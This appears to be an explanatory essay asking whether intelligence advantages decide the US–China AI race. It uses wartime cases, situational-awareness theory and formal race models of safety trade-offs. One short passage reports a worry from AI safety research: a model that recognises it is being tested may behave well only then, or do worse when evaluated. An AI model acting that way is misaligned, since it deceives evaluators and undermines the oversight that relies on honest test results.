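# Do advantages in monitoring and intelligence decide outcomes in AI competition?

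## What an intelligence advantage is and what it means to decide a race

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and companies and governments in both countries treat the work as a race. To learn about each other, rivals study satellite pictures of data centres, test each other's products, read each other's papers and sometimes spy. An intelligence asymmetry exists when one rival can find out more than the other. ("Intelligence" is used here in the military sense of information about a rival, not the ability of an AI model.) Military historians have long argued over whether such an advantage decides who wins, and AI policymakers now face the same question with much less history to go on.

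### The competitors and the prize

The frontier means the most capable models of the time, and a frontier developer is a company or state project that builds them. The leading American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. China has more developers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides them into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok) and a handful of startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies at the frontier against a changing group of dozens in China.

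Every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, put the gap at up to nine months.

Much of the American lead rests on compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies own more than 70% of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share alone at roughly a quarter, the equivalent of about five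 million H100s.

The United States and China want different things from AI, so who has won at a given moment can depend on which contest is being judged. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an American bet that the best models will bring lasting strategic advantage, and a Chinese bet on cheap, good-enough models spread through the whole economy and exported abroad. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at "artificial general intelligence" and that China's industry is running several races at once, including in efficiency, adoption and robotics. There is also a military contest, which may move more slowly. The Cipher Brief, a national security site, argues that a lead of a few months in models is close to meaningless for armed forces that need years to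 absorb the technology.

Much of the competition in AI is hidden from rivals. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that make it up, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Most top American developers guard their weights and sell access to their models, while many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download. But even a developer that publishes its weights may have a better model it hasn't released, and this internal capability is the hardest thing for a rival to judge. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often hold their best models for months before release, while Chinese labs seem to rush theirs out, so it adds two months to the estimated American lead. Carlos Perez, a security specialist whom The Cipher Brief interviewed, says instead that China runs models outsiders cannot test,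 so the real gap could be smaller or larger than the public one.

Neither government gains by disclosing its progress or constraints, and the companies don't either. JPMorganChase concludes that the true state of the competition rarely becomes visible until a release reveals it, as DeepSeek's R1 model did in January 2025. Outsiders also learn less from published research than they used to. Chan reports that American firms now share less of their most advanced research as costs have grown.

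### Three uses of intelligence

People use the one word for three activities that work quite differently.

A rival may want to learn where the other side stands. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

A competitor may want to take what the other side knows. An AI developer can do this by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused several Chinese labs of distillation.

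In wartime, a state wants to find the other side's forces. US intelligence agencies warned in their March 2026 threat assessment that AI had already influenced the choice of targets in recent conflicts, according to The Cipher Brief.

Knowing where a rival stands in the race is useful only if it changes a decision. If Washington would have done the same thing whether Horinger held 7% or 70% of Colossus 2's capacity, the estimate made no difference. Stolen know-how improves the taker's own product without any such decision, and keeps doing so after the victim discovers the theft. The location of an enemy column is very useful for a few hours and then almost useless. Evidence about one of these activities is therefore a poor guide to the others. The richest historical record is about finding forces in war, while the present AI competition consists mostly of judging where rivals stand and copying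 them.

A single act can serve two of these purposes. Someone who steals a model's weights learns how good the model is and also gets the model.

### What it means to decide

An intelligence advantage decides an outcome if a different side would have won without it, all else equal. Nobody can rerun a war or a technology race, so the test requires reasoning about events that did not happen. Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, gives an unusually careful example. Ultra was the codename for the intelligence the Allies got by decrypting the more important enemy ciphers, and Hinsley, a Cambridge historian, asked how the war would have gone without it.

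Hinsley thought the Allies would still have won without Ultra. Britain had survived with little benefit from it until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Soviets survived the first offensives without any (so far as he knew), and the United States entered the war that December. But he argued that Ultra shortened the war, because without it Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, the U-boats would have held the Atlantic for longer, and the Normandy landings might have been delayed from 1944 to 1946. Even he may have overestimated the effect. An official history of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, holds that Bletchley Park's part in shortening the war has been exaggerated, according to The National's *Bletchley Park's contribution to Britain's Second World War effort 'overstated'*.

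By the counterfactual test, Ultra did not decide the war, but if Hinsley is right, it did decide some contests within it. He credits Ultra alone with stopping Rommel from exploiting his victory at Gazala in the summer of 1942, and with the success in steering convoys around the U-boats in the second half of 1941, when Britain's other anti-submarine defences were "woefully weak". A claim that intelligence was decisive is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the contest. In AI, reaching a particular capability first is a different contest from achieving lasting dominance.

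ChinaTalk provides figures for applying the test to AI. It builds on work by IFP, an American think tank, which puts the compute of the top US labs at roughly 16 times that of the Chinese labs. That advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation reduces the lead by about six and a half months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measures. On these figures, the gap would double without distillation, but the US would lead either way. The figures are uncertain because there is little evidence on how much distillation helps. ChinaTalk's term for what China gains, "drafting", after the cyclist who rides in another's slipstream, also covers things that would not count as intelligence successes, such as reading an American lab's blog posts.

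Most of what intelligence does falls short of deciding anything. It can speed a side up, as in ChinaTalk's estimate. It can save money: of two otherwise identical labs, the one that waits a few months may get the same training data for a tenth of the price. It might also prevent a panic. When DeepSeek's model appeared, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, and investors with a better view of Chinese progress would have had less to be shocked by. (Better information does not always calm people. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds that Americans go on fearing a secret Chinese advantage although evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind.)

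Intelligence can also affect the risk of disaster. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that democracies can slow AI development for safety only by as much as they lead. A leader that thinks its rival is one month behind, when it is actually nine months behind, may skip safety tests that it had ample time to run. It wins the race in either case, but skipping the tests could leave it with a less safe system, which could matter more than who wins.

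Hastening an outcome can sometimes amount to deciding it. Hinsley saw this in his own exercise. If the war had dragged on to 1946, Germany would have had a finished Atlantic Wall, new types of U-boat, and jet and rocket aircraft, and he declined to guess what would have happened on the eastern front or with the atomic bomb. A delay can decide an outcome only if something else is due to happen in the meantime. In AI the obvious candidate is automated research. ChinaTalk points out that a model that can code on its own can help to build its successor, and if each model speeds up work on the next, six months at the right moment could be worth far more than six months today.

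### From collection to action

Keegan, in *Intelligence in war*, named five stages that information goes through before it has an effect: acquisition, delivery, acceptance, interpretation and implementation. For a race it helps to split the last stage in two, because a side can fail to act because it lacks the means, or it can act too late. The steps are then to collect the information, interpret it, be believed, have the means to act, and act before the rival adapts. Mica Endsley's definition of situational awareness (perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next) covers only the early steps. If each of the five steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, all five would succeed about one time in three.

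Collection fails when a cipher goes unbroken and, less obviously, when the information arrives late. The detection lag is the time between a rival's action and the other side learning of it. Until midway through the battle of Gazala, British codebreakers read the German army's Enigma messages at least a week after they were sent.

Interpreting intelligence is a separate task from collecting it. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, American codebreakers knew that a large Japanese force was going to attack a place the Japanese called "AF", but they weren't certain where it was. To find out whether it was Midway, they had the base there send an unencrypted report that its water plant had broken down. They soon settled the question by intercepting a Japanese message that AF was short of water (Elder, 2006, *Intelligence in War*).

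Leaders then have to believe the intelligence. Richard Betts, a political scientist, argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that major failures of warning owe more to leaders' psychology than to analysts who missed the data. Kitchens, in *Crisis and Intelligence*, quotes Betts's view that collectors seldom make the crucial mistakes, analysts occasionally do, and the decision makers who read the analysis make them most often. Hinsley thought that the Allies might have avoided the defeat at Arnhem and the surprise in the Ardennes, both in the last nine months of the war, had they considered the Ultra decrypts more carefully.

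Crete is the standard case of a side that knew the enemy's plan but could not act on it. In May 1941 the defenders had full details of the German attack in good time. They inflicted very heavy losses but still lost the island. Keegan concluded from cases like this that force counts in the end and foreknowledge does not. Warner, in *Intelligence in War*, a review in the CIA's own journal, called the thesis unoriginal but not a bad one, and could think of no working historian of intelligence who disagreed. Two years later, in the same journal, Elder disagreed, arguing that intelligence was the decisive element in five battles where the better-informed side won against the odds. Yet he concedes that intelligence alone won none of them. Much of this disagreement disappears under the counterfactual test, by which intelligence is decisive if the winner would have lost without it, even if intelligence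 alone could not have won. At Midway, for example, Admiral Nimitz needed both the decrypts and three carriers to place in ambush.

The same link matters for AI. A company that stole the weights of the best American model would still need chips to run it and more chips to improve it.

Finally, rivals adapt, and they can do so without knowing what gave them away. In the second half of 1941 the British used decrypts to sink so many of Rommel's supply ships that Germany sent more aircraft and U-boats to the Mediterranean. These neutralised Malta, the base for the attacks, so the decrypts lost their value even though the British could still read the enemy's messages. Rivals can also cut off the intelligence itself. U-boats returned to the north Atlantic in the autumn of 1942 with a new Enigma key, and Allied shipping losses soared until Bletchley broke it in December. American AI developers are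 similarly hiding their models' full reasoning from users to hinder distillation, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

In November 1961, presenting an award to the departing CIA director Allen Dulles, President Kennedy told the agency's staff, "Your successes are unheralded--your failures are trumpeted" (Kennedy (1961), in *Remarks Upon Presenting an Award to Allen W. Dulles*). This is a fair description of a sampling problem. An agency that has broken a code keeps quiet so that it can go on reading the messages, while investigators publish volumes about a failure like Pearl Harbor. A CIA review of Betts's later book *Enemies of Intelligence* adds that disasters are unambiguous, whereas successes are hard to measure even for people with access to the files.

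Secrecy also distorts histories that never mention intelligence. Ultra stayed secret until the 1970s, so for about thirty years the standard accounts of the war attributed its effects to other causes, and a careful reader would have concluded that codebreaking mattered little. Nobody can say how much of the present AI competition is being misexplained in the same way. The US government has requested $81.9 billion for its national intelligence programme for the 2027 fiscal year, and ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) discloses almost nothing beyond that total.

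Choosing cases by hand creates the opposite error. In all five of Elder's battles, which do not include Crete, good intelligence preceded a victory.

Wealth also makes the effect of intelligence hard to isolate. Satellites, intercept stations and analysts cost money, so the better-informed side often has more tanks too. By the time of El Alamein in October 1942, the British were reading a continuous stream of Ultra, but they also outnumbered the enemy about five to one in tanks and in the air. Hinsley gave more of the credit to this numerical advantage than to Ultra. A simple count of wars would therefore find that the side with better intelligence tends to win, even if the intelligence had contributed nothing.

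In AI, the bias may run the other way. The side that is behind has more to copy, and according to ChinaTalk, the Chinese labs, which are poorer and still trailing, benefit more. Someone who looked only at the standings could conclude that copying doesn't help, even though the copier might be twice as far behind without it.

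## What situational awareness means

Situational awareness is the understanding of what is going on that someone has to form between collecting information and acting on it. Fighter pilots first used the phrase to describe how hard it is to keep track of an air battle, and psychologists took it up in the 1980s. Its meaning has since become vaguer as the phrase has spread to armies, governments and AI policy.

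### Endsley's three levels

The standard definition of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who published it in 1988 and developed it into a full theory in 1995. It has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. A pilot perceives a mark on the radar, comprehends that it is an enemy fighter turning towards him, and projects where it will be in ten seconds.

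Endsley distinguishes situation awareness from decisions and results. In her chapter in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), she writes that good awareness improves the odds of performing well but doesn't guarantee it. She cites an analysis of human error in aircraft accidents in which 26.6% of the cases involved poor decisions by crews who seemed to understand their situation well enough.

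Poor awareness does not always lead to disaster either. A disoriented pilot is safer at high altitude than near the ground, and a fighter pilot who has lost track of his opponent may be fine if the opponent has also lost track of him. Similarly, in an AI race, a developer with a long lead can tolerate some ignorance about its rivals, and when two rivals are equally ignorant, their ignorance may not give either one an advantage.

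Richard Pew, in the same volume, compares a person's actual awareness with two standards. Ideal awareness is everything that experts, with time to judge, would say the person needed to know. Attainable awareness is the part of this that the person could have got from the information available. Charles Billings, another contributor, concludes that people need training or clearer displays if they know less than they could have, but need new information if even a perfect observer would have known too little.

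### What the critics say

Endsley treats awareness as a state of knowledge, distinct from the process of acquiring it, because two people can reach the same understanding in different ways. *Situation awareness systems, states and processes* (2015) argues that the state and the process depend on each other. What people already believe affects where they look next, and Endsley herself writes that people tend to see what they expect to see. An intelligence agency that thinks an attack is unlikely may therefore look less hard for signs of one.

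A more damaging objection is that the concept only relabels failures. A pilot flies into a mountain, and investigators conclude that he lost situational awareness, citing the crash itself as evidence. John Flach, a psychologist, compares this to the old explanation of heat by a substance called "caloric". Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, complain that such explanations swap one label for another and that no evidence could refute them. Their worked example is complacency among people who supervise automated systems, but Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, say the criticism is also aimed at situational awareness.

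The US Air Force once had commanders and fellow pilots rate the situational awareness of 200 combat pilots, on a scale so broad that Pew thought it measured combat skill instead. Finding that pilots with high ratings on such a scale win more fights would show nothing about awareness.

The best reply to the charge of circularity is to measure awareness separately from the outcome. Endsley freezes a flight simulation partway through, asks the pilot what is happening and compares the answers with the truth. A pilot can then score well and still crash. Endsley's 2019 meta-analysis found that measured awareness predicts performance, but it left out results that were not statistically significant, so it probably overstates the link. Endsley had earlier argued in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* that her critics had misread her model, and Wickens (2015) largely agrees with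 her in *Situation Awareness*.

Researchers can't pause a war to question the generals, so the nearest equivalent is a document written before anyone knew the outcome, such as an intelligence estimate.

Researchers also dispute whose awareness counts. Salmon, Walker and Stanton, in *Broken components versus broken systems*, argue that awareness belongs to a whole system of people and equipment. They discuss a 2007 collision at a level crossing near Kerang, Australia, in which 11 passengers died after a lorry driver failed to notice an approaching train. He had driven the route once a week for seven years without meeting a train. But word of earlier near misses had not spread through the railway system, a risk-assessment tool had raised too little concern, and features of the crossing hid the train from view. A jury acquitted the driver. Their account of Kerang is persuasive, but their theory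 is less so. They explain why a system loses awareness by calling awareness an "emergent property", which explains little more than the label they want to replace. Still, governments often have the same problem as the railway at Kerang, because one office holds a crucial fact that someone in another office needs.

### From the cockpit to the state

Armies try to solve this problem with a common operational picture, a shared display of where friendly and enemy forces are, so that people in different places can work from the same facts. In *Network Centric Warfare*, a 1999 book from a Pentagon research programme, Alberts, Garstka and Stein acknowledge that such a display contains mostly explicit information, such as positions and weather. An enemy's tactics and intentions need interpretation and are much harder to pass on. A common picture therefore helps an army share perception, but two officers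 looking at the same map can still disagree about what the enemy is trying to do.

Network-centric warfare also covers how forces act on the shared picture. An air-defence battery traditionally relied on its own radar, and only its own commander could order it to fire. In a networked force, another commander could use that radar or those missiles when it made sense. Alberts and colleagues took much of their inspiration from business. When the bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell moved its US government bond trading onto a network, customers could usually complete a trade in two seconds, while even large customers needed at least 30 seconds through a human trader. The bank was soon taking market share from its competitors.

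Information superiority is the advantage that such a network is meant to exploit. The Pentagon's official definition at the time covered only keeping one's own information flowing while exploiting or blocking the enemy's. Alberts and colleagues preferred to define it as the state a side reaches when it gets a competitive advantage from knowing more. By this definition, a side that knows more but gains nothing from it never had information superiority, so no defeat could count against the theory. This is the same circular reasoning as with the pilot and the mountain. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff were more careful, stating in guidance quoted in Route Fifty's *The Joint Chiefs take aim at IT* (2000) that information superiority "is not an end in itself" and helps only when forces turn it into better knowledge and decisions.

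Decision advantage, a phrase that became popular later, means deciding better or faster than the opponent. A side can gain it by learning more itself or by making its enemy less certain. *Navy 2020 Information Superiority Vision encompasses the electromagnetic spectrum* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2020) reports on a US Navy document built around this idea. The idea owes much to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Supporters of network-centric warfare also promised to get "inside" the enemy's loop. But Smith complained in *Network-Centric Warfare* that descriptions of the technology left people asking what it brings to warfare.

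These ideas differ in how closely they link information to victory. Having a common operational picture does not imply winning. Under decision advantage, a well-informed side may still dither, but acting quickly is assumed to help. The strong version of network-centric warfare comes closest to equating knowing more with winning. Hammes writes in *War Isn't A Rational Business* that its early advocates believed an overmatched enemy would have no choice but to submit. The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, in *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, saw encouraging progress in Afghanistan and Iraq, although quick battlefield victories in both countries were followed by years of insurgency. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* later called the promise of lifting the fog of war tempting.

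Hammes, a US Marine colonel writing in 1998, thought the promise was false. In Somalia in 1993, the Americans had far better sensors but could not use them to see inside buildings or tell fighters from civilians. The Somali militia knew where the American troops were, which routes they would use and how they would react if a helicopter came down. Speed did not always help either. Israel could react faster than its opponents in Lebanon in 1982 and in the first Palestinian uprising, but they responded by prolonging the fight until Israel lost the will to continue.

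One of Hammes's examples of American sensors failing was that, after seven years of close attention, the United States still could not locate Saddam Hussein's weapons of mass destruction. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had no stockpiles, so the failure was mostly one of comprehension rather than perception.

### Israel in October 1973

On 5 October 1973 Israel's military intelligence directorate issued an estimate in which it listed signs of an Egyptian offensive but judged war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon. Because the analysts wrote the estimate before the attack, it shows what they believed without hindsight.

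The Israelis had perceived the build-up well. Aerial photographs had just shown an exceptionally large Egyptian force along the Suez Canal. Syrian troops had massed opposite the Golan Heights, and the Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria.

The analysts misread what all this meant. They believed a theory, later known as the Concept, that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. They therefore concluded that the Egyptian troops were on exercise, as Cairo said, and that the Syrians were probably afraid of an Israeli attack. The theory was reasonable, since it rested on excellent sources inside Egypt and had recently passed a test. In the spring of 1973 Israel had prepared for an attack that never came, while the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had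 rightly thought war unlikely. But in late 1972 President Sadat had decided to fight a limited war without waiting for the aircraft, so analysts still working from his old conditions could hardly project his next move.

More photographs would not have helped much, because another thousand tanks would have looked like a bigger exercise. Better sensors improve perception but not the other two levels. An agent close to the enemy's leader is a partial exception, since he can report intentions directly. Such a warning reached Israel in the early hours of 6 October and finally persuaded the government to mobilise, only hours before the attack. By most accounts Israel also had secret listening devices in Egypt that Zeira declined to activate for most of the crisis, partly because he thought war so unlikely. If so, his faulty comprehension also limited Israel's perception.

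By the counterfactual test, the surprise may well have decided the first battle, since fewer than 500 Israeli soldiers were holding the forts along the canal when the Egyptians crossed. It did not decide the war militarily. Israel recovered, and by the ceasefire its army was across the canal and about 100 kilometres from Cairo, though more than 2,500 of its soldiers had been killed. Sadat had wanted a limited success that would reopen diplomacy, and he got it. Israel returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt under a peace treaty signed in 1979.

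### The three levels in an AI race

Perceiving a rival's AI programme means knowing observable facts about it, such as how many chips it has, how much power its data centres draw, which models it has released and how well those models do on tests. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing capacity at Horinger is an example of this kind of knowledge.

Comprehension means working out what those facts imply about the rival's position. A data centre can look much the same from above whether it is training a new model or serving customers. A cheap and capable model, like the DeepSeek model that surprised investors, might come from clever engineering or from distilling a stronger model. The difference matters because a lab that depends on distillation would slow down if it lost access to the stronger model.

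Comprehension also covers the rival's aims. An analyst who assumes that China is racing for artificial general intelligence will see a new data centre as a bid for dominance. Another, who accepts Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers have other goals, may see it as a way to run cheap services for factories. Chan may well be right, but Israel's analysts were also right about Sadat until he changed his mind, and either assumption about China could become a new Concept.

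Projection means judging when the rival will reach a particular capability, what it will do then, and how it would respond if one's own side sped up or slowed down. Wickens singles out projection as an important and difficult part of situational awareness even in ordinary settings, and fast AI progress makes it harder.

Information about a rival goes out of date. Suppose a rival's capability, on some measure, doubles every 12 months, and the other side learns of each result three months late. By then, the rival is about 19% beyond that result. If capability doubles every three months, the same lag leaves the rival twice as capable as it appears.

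Errors about the rate of progress also compound. If an analyst knows only that the doubling time is between 12 and 18 months, the high forecast for a year ahead is about 1.26 times the low one. If the doubling time is between four and six months, the same proportional uncertainty makes the high forecast twice the low one. The rate may also change as AI takes over more of the research.

People usually project what will happen next by recognising a familiar pattern. In Endsley's model, experts have learned many typical situations from experience, so they can see at once how a new one is likely to develop. No AI race has finished yet, so analysts must use patterns from nuclear weapons, aircraft or commercial software, and they have little basis for choosing between them.

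Pew's distinction suggests that better collection might help more in AI than it would have in 1973. Israel's analysts could have learned more from the evidence they already had. In AI, even a perfect analyst often couldn't determine from the available evidence how capable a rival's unreleased models are, so a well-placed source could provide information that better analysis could not. But someone who knew how good a rival's best model is today still wouldn't know what the rival plans to do with it or how good the next one will be.

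### Two other uses of the phrase

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He used the phrase to mean understanding how far and how fast AI would advance, which he thought only a few hundred people did, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs. He considered it strikingly plausible that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. This is what Endsley calls projection, but of a technology rather than a rival. He also argued that the United States must stay ahead of China and protect its labs' secrets, but somebody could share his forecast without knowing what Chinese labs have built.

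AI safety researchers say a model has situational awareness if it knows facts about itself and its circumstances, such as that it is a language model, or whether someone is testing it or using it for real work. They worry that a model that can recognise a test could behave well only during tests. A rival that tests a released model could also underestimate it if the model does worse when it detects an evaluation.

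## Models of a race in which rivals know each other's capabilities

Economists can isolate the effect of intelligence about rivals by modeling a race, varying how much the competitors know about one another, and holding everything else fixed. They then work out who wins and how recklessly. The conclusions follow strictly from the assumptions, so the only open question is whether real AI developers are enough like the modeled ones.

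### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which several later papers extend or answer, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

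A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team builds a working AI, the first team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so a larger μ makes capability matter more compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. That will seldom change the winner if μ is 10, but it nearly always can if μ is 0.1.

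Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, at which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. For example, with two teams and e = 1, each team wants only to win with an AI that works, so it picks the safety level s that maximizes the product of s and its chance of winning.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Both teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, it overtakes the other in the races it would have lost by less than ε, which happen with probability ε/μ. Each race gained is worth s. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain, sε/μ, equals the loss, ε/2, when s = μ/2.

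A team that knows its own capability but not its rival's can choose its safety level based on its capability. Suppose the rival sets its safety at half its capability y, so that its score is y/2. A team with capability x and safety s then wins if y is below 2(x − s), and the chance of that is proportional to x − s. The product s(x − s) is largest at s = x/2. The team's best reply is therefore to set its safety at half its capability too, so both teams do this, and weaker teams take more risk.

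When both teams know everything, only the gap Δ between their capabilities matters. To win, the weaker team must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. The leader therefore sets its safety at exactly Δ, the highest level at which the weaker team can't win even by dropping its own safety to zero.

The same reasoning applies to any number of teams and any level of enmity up to 1. In the table, each safety level has a maximum of 1.

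| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Disaster risk with two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ / (en) | 0 |
| Only its own capability | x / (en − e + 1), where x is its capability | 1/3 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e, where Δ is its lead | 5/12, or about 0.42 |

With μ = 2, teams that know no one's capability, including their own, take every precaution. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner's capability averages 4/3 and its safety averages 2/3, so the average risk is 1/3. If teams know each other's capabilities as well, the leader is more than 1 ahead in a quarter of races and takes every precaution. In the other three quarters its risk averages 5/9, so the overall risk is 5/12.

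The most capable team wins in every row of the table. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, all choose the same level of safety, so the most capable one scores highest. Teams that know only their own capability give up some of it for safety, but never so much that a weaker team passes them. A leader that can see its rivals' capabilities takes just enough risk to stay in front. Knowledge therefore doesn't decide who wins by the counterfactual test, but it does raise the chance of disaster from zero to 42%.

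Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that the teams would be better off not knowing. But the safest case, in which teams don't know even their own capabilities, is also the least realistic. In 2013 they could argue that AI researchers were effectively in that position, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would lead there. Developers now know a good deal about their own models, so the relevant comparison is between teams that know only their own capabilities and teams that also know their rivals'. The model's results on this comparison are mixed. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is about 56% if teams know only their own capabilities and about 42% if they also know each other's.

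The number of competitors can matter more than what they know. With five teams instead of two (and e = 1, μ = 2 as before), the disaster risk is 60% even if the teams know nothing about capabilities, and about 67% in both of the other cases. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar effect in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Once there are more than a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each expects reaching the goal to do more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. These dangers can arise without any difference in intelligence between rivals, and better intelligence alone would not obviously remove them.

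### When only one side can see

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same kind of knowledge, so they never model an intelligence asymmetry, but their set-up makes it easy to construct one. The following example is an illustration, not a result from their paper, and it is not an equilibrium because one team fails to react.

If two teams compete with e = 1 and μ = 1 and neither knows either team's capability, both choose a safety level of s = 0.5, each wins half the time, and the disaster risk is 50%. If one team then learns both capabilities while the other, unaware of this, stays at 0.5, the informed team picks the highest safety level that still wins. It can raise its safety to just under 0.7 if it is ahead by 0.2 in capability, but has to go just below 0.3 if it is behind by 0.2. If it is behind by more than 0.5, it can't win.

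| Informed team's position | Share of races | Winner | Average disaster risk | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead by more than 0.5 | 12.5% | Informed team | 0% | 0 |
| Within 0.5 either way | 75% | Informed team | 50% | 37.5 points |
| Behind by more than 0.5 | 12.5% | Uninformed team | 50% | 6.25 points |

The informed team's chance of winning rises from 50% to 87.5%. Intelligence decides the winner here in 37.5% of all races, or half of the close ones, where the informed team is weaker and would have lost without it. The risk of disaster also falls slightly, to 43.75%, because a team that knows how much it needs to win by doesn't give up more safety than necessary.

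Those gains depend on the watched team not suspecting that it is being watched. If it suspects that its rival can see its capability but has to guess its safety, it can secretly cut its safety from 0.50 to 0.49. The informed team, which planned to win each close race by a tiny margin, then loses all of them, and the watched team wins about 88% of the time.

If the informed team can also see safety levels, that trick fails, and the watched team has to take more risk openly. It wins only if it is ahead by more than its own safety level, which happens with probability (1 − s)²/2. The watched team maximises this probability multiplied by s, which gives s = 1/3. The informed team still wins 78% of races, but the disaster risk rises to 55%. That is higher than when neither side knew anything, so the informed team's advantage makes this race more dangerous when the other team suspects it, although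 it made the race safer when it was secret.

### How much a small lead is worth

In the Armstrong model a team that is ahead by a millionth wins for certain. That assumption drives much of the result, since it makes the last scrap of safety worth sacrificing in a close race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax it by letting luck play a part. They keep the trade-off between capability and safety but have two states compete, and they write the first state's chance of winning as

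exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the stronger performer always wins, and the model turns into Armstrong's.

Decisiveness (m) matters most when rivals know that they are evenly matched. Suppose two equal states have maximal enmity. If one reduces its safety (s) by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, a gain worth smε/4. It also loses ε/2, because the half of races it would have won anyway become less safe. The gain and loss are equal at s = 2/m. If m is 2 or less, both states still take every precaution. At m = 6 their safety falls to a third, and in Armstrong's limiting case it falls to zero.

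Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are often safer when capabilities are public. States that learn they are close cut corners, while a state that learns it is far ahead can be careful. In a very decisive race, the danger from close contests outweighs the safety gained when one state is far ahead. As decisiveness falls, evenly matched states quickly become more careful, because a slight lead no longer helps much. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that cut corners without knowing whether their rival is far ahead or just as weak. These states become more careful much more slowly as decisiveness falls.

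In the model's main worked case, with capabilities ranging up to 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is the more dangerous condition only when m is above about 6. The threshold depends on these settings, but it suggests that the information hazard is a special case, confined to races where even small leads reliably win. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as knowing only one's own strength.

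Luck also lets shared knowledge affect who wins. Suppose m is 6, enmity is maximal and one state is 0.5 more capable than the other. If neither knows anything about capabilities, both take the same precautions, and the stronger state wins about 95% of the time. If both know the gap, the model gives a safety level of about 0.58 for the leader and about 0.23 for the laggard. The leader's chance of winning drops to 71%, which it accepts because it prefers a less certain victory with an AI that is more likely to work. Someone who saw only the results of such races might conclude that good intelligence had helped the weaker side.

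Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low for a new technology and high for an improvement on an existing one, and they think it rises as a project matures. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so an extra dollar might have achieved a great deal or nothing. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast how long the work would take. Frontier AI models mostly improve on earlier ones, which points towards high decisiveness. The steady American lead over China is weaker evidence of high decisiveness than it looks, since a country with 16 times the compute ought to win even a fairly random race. To estimate m, we need to know whether a country with a small advantage would win too.

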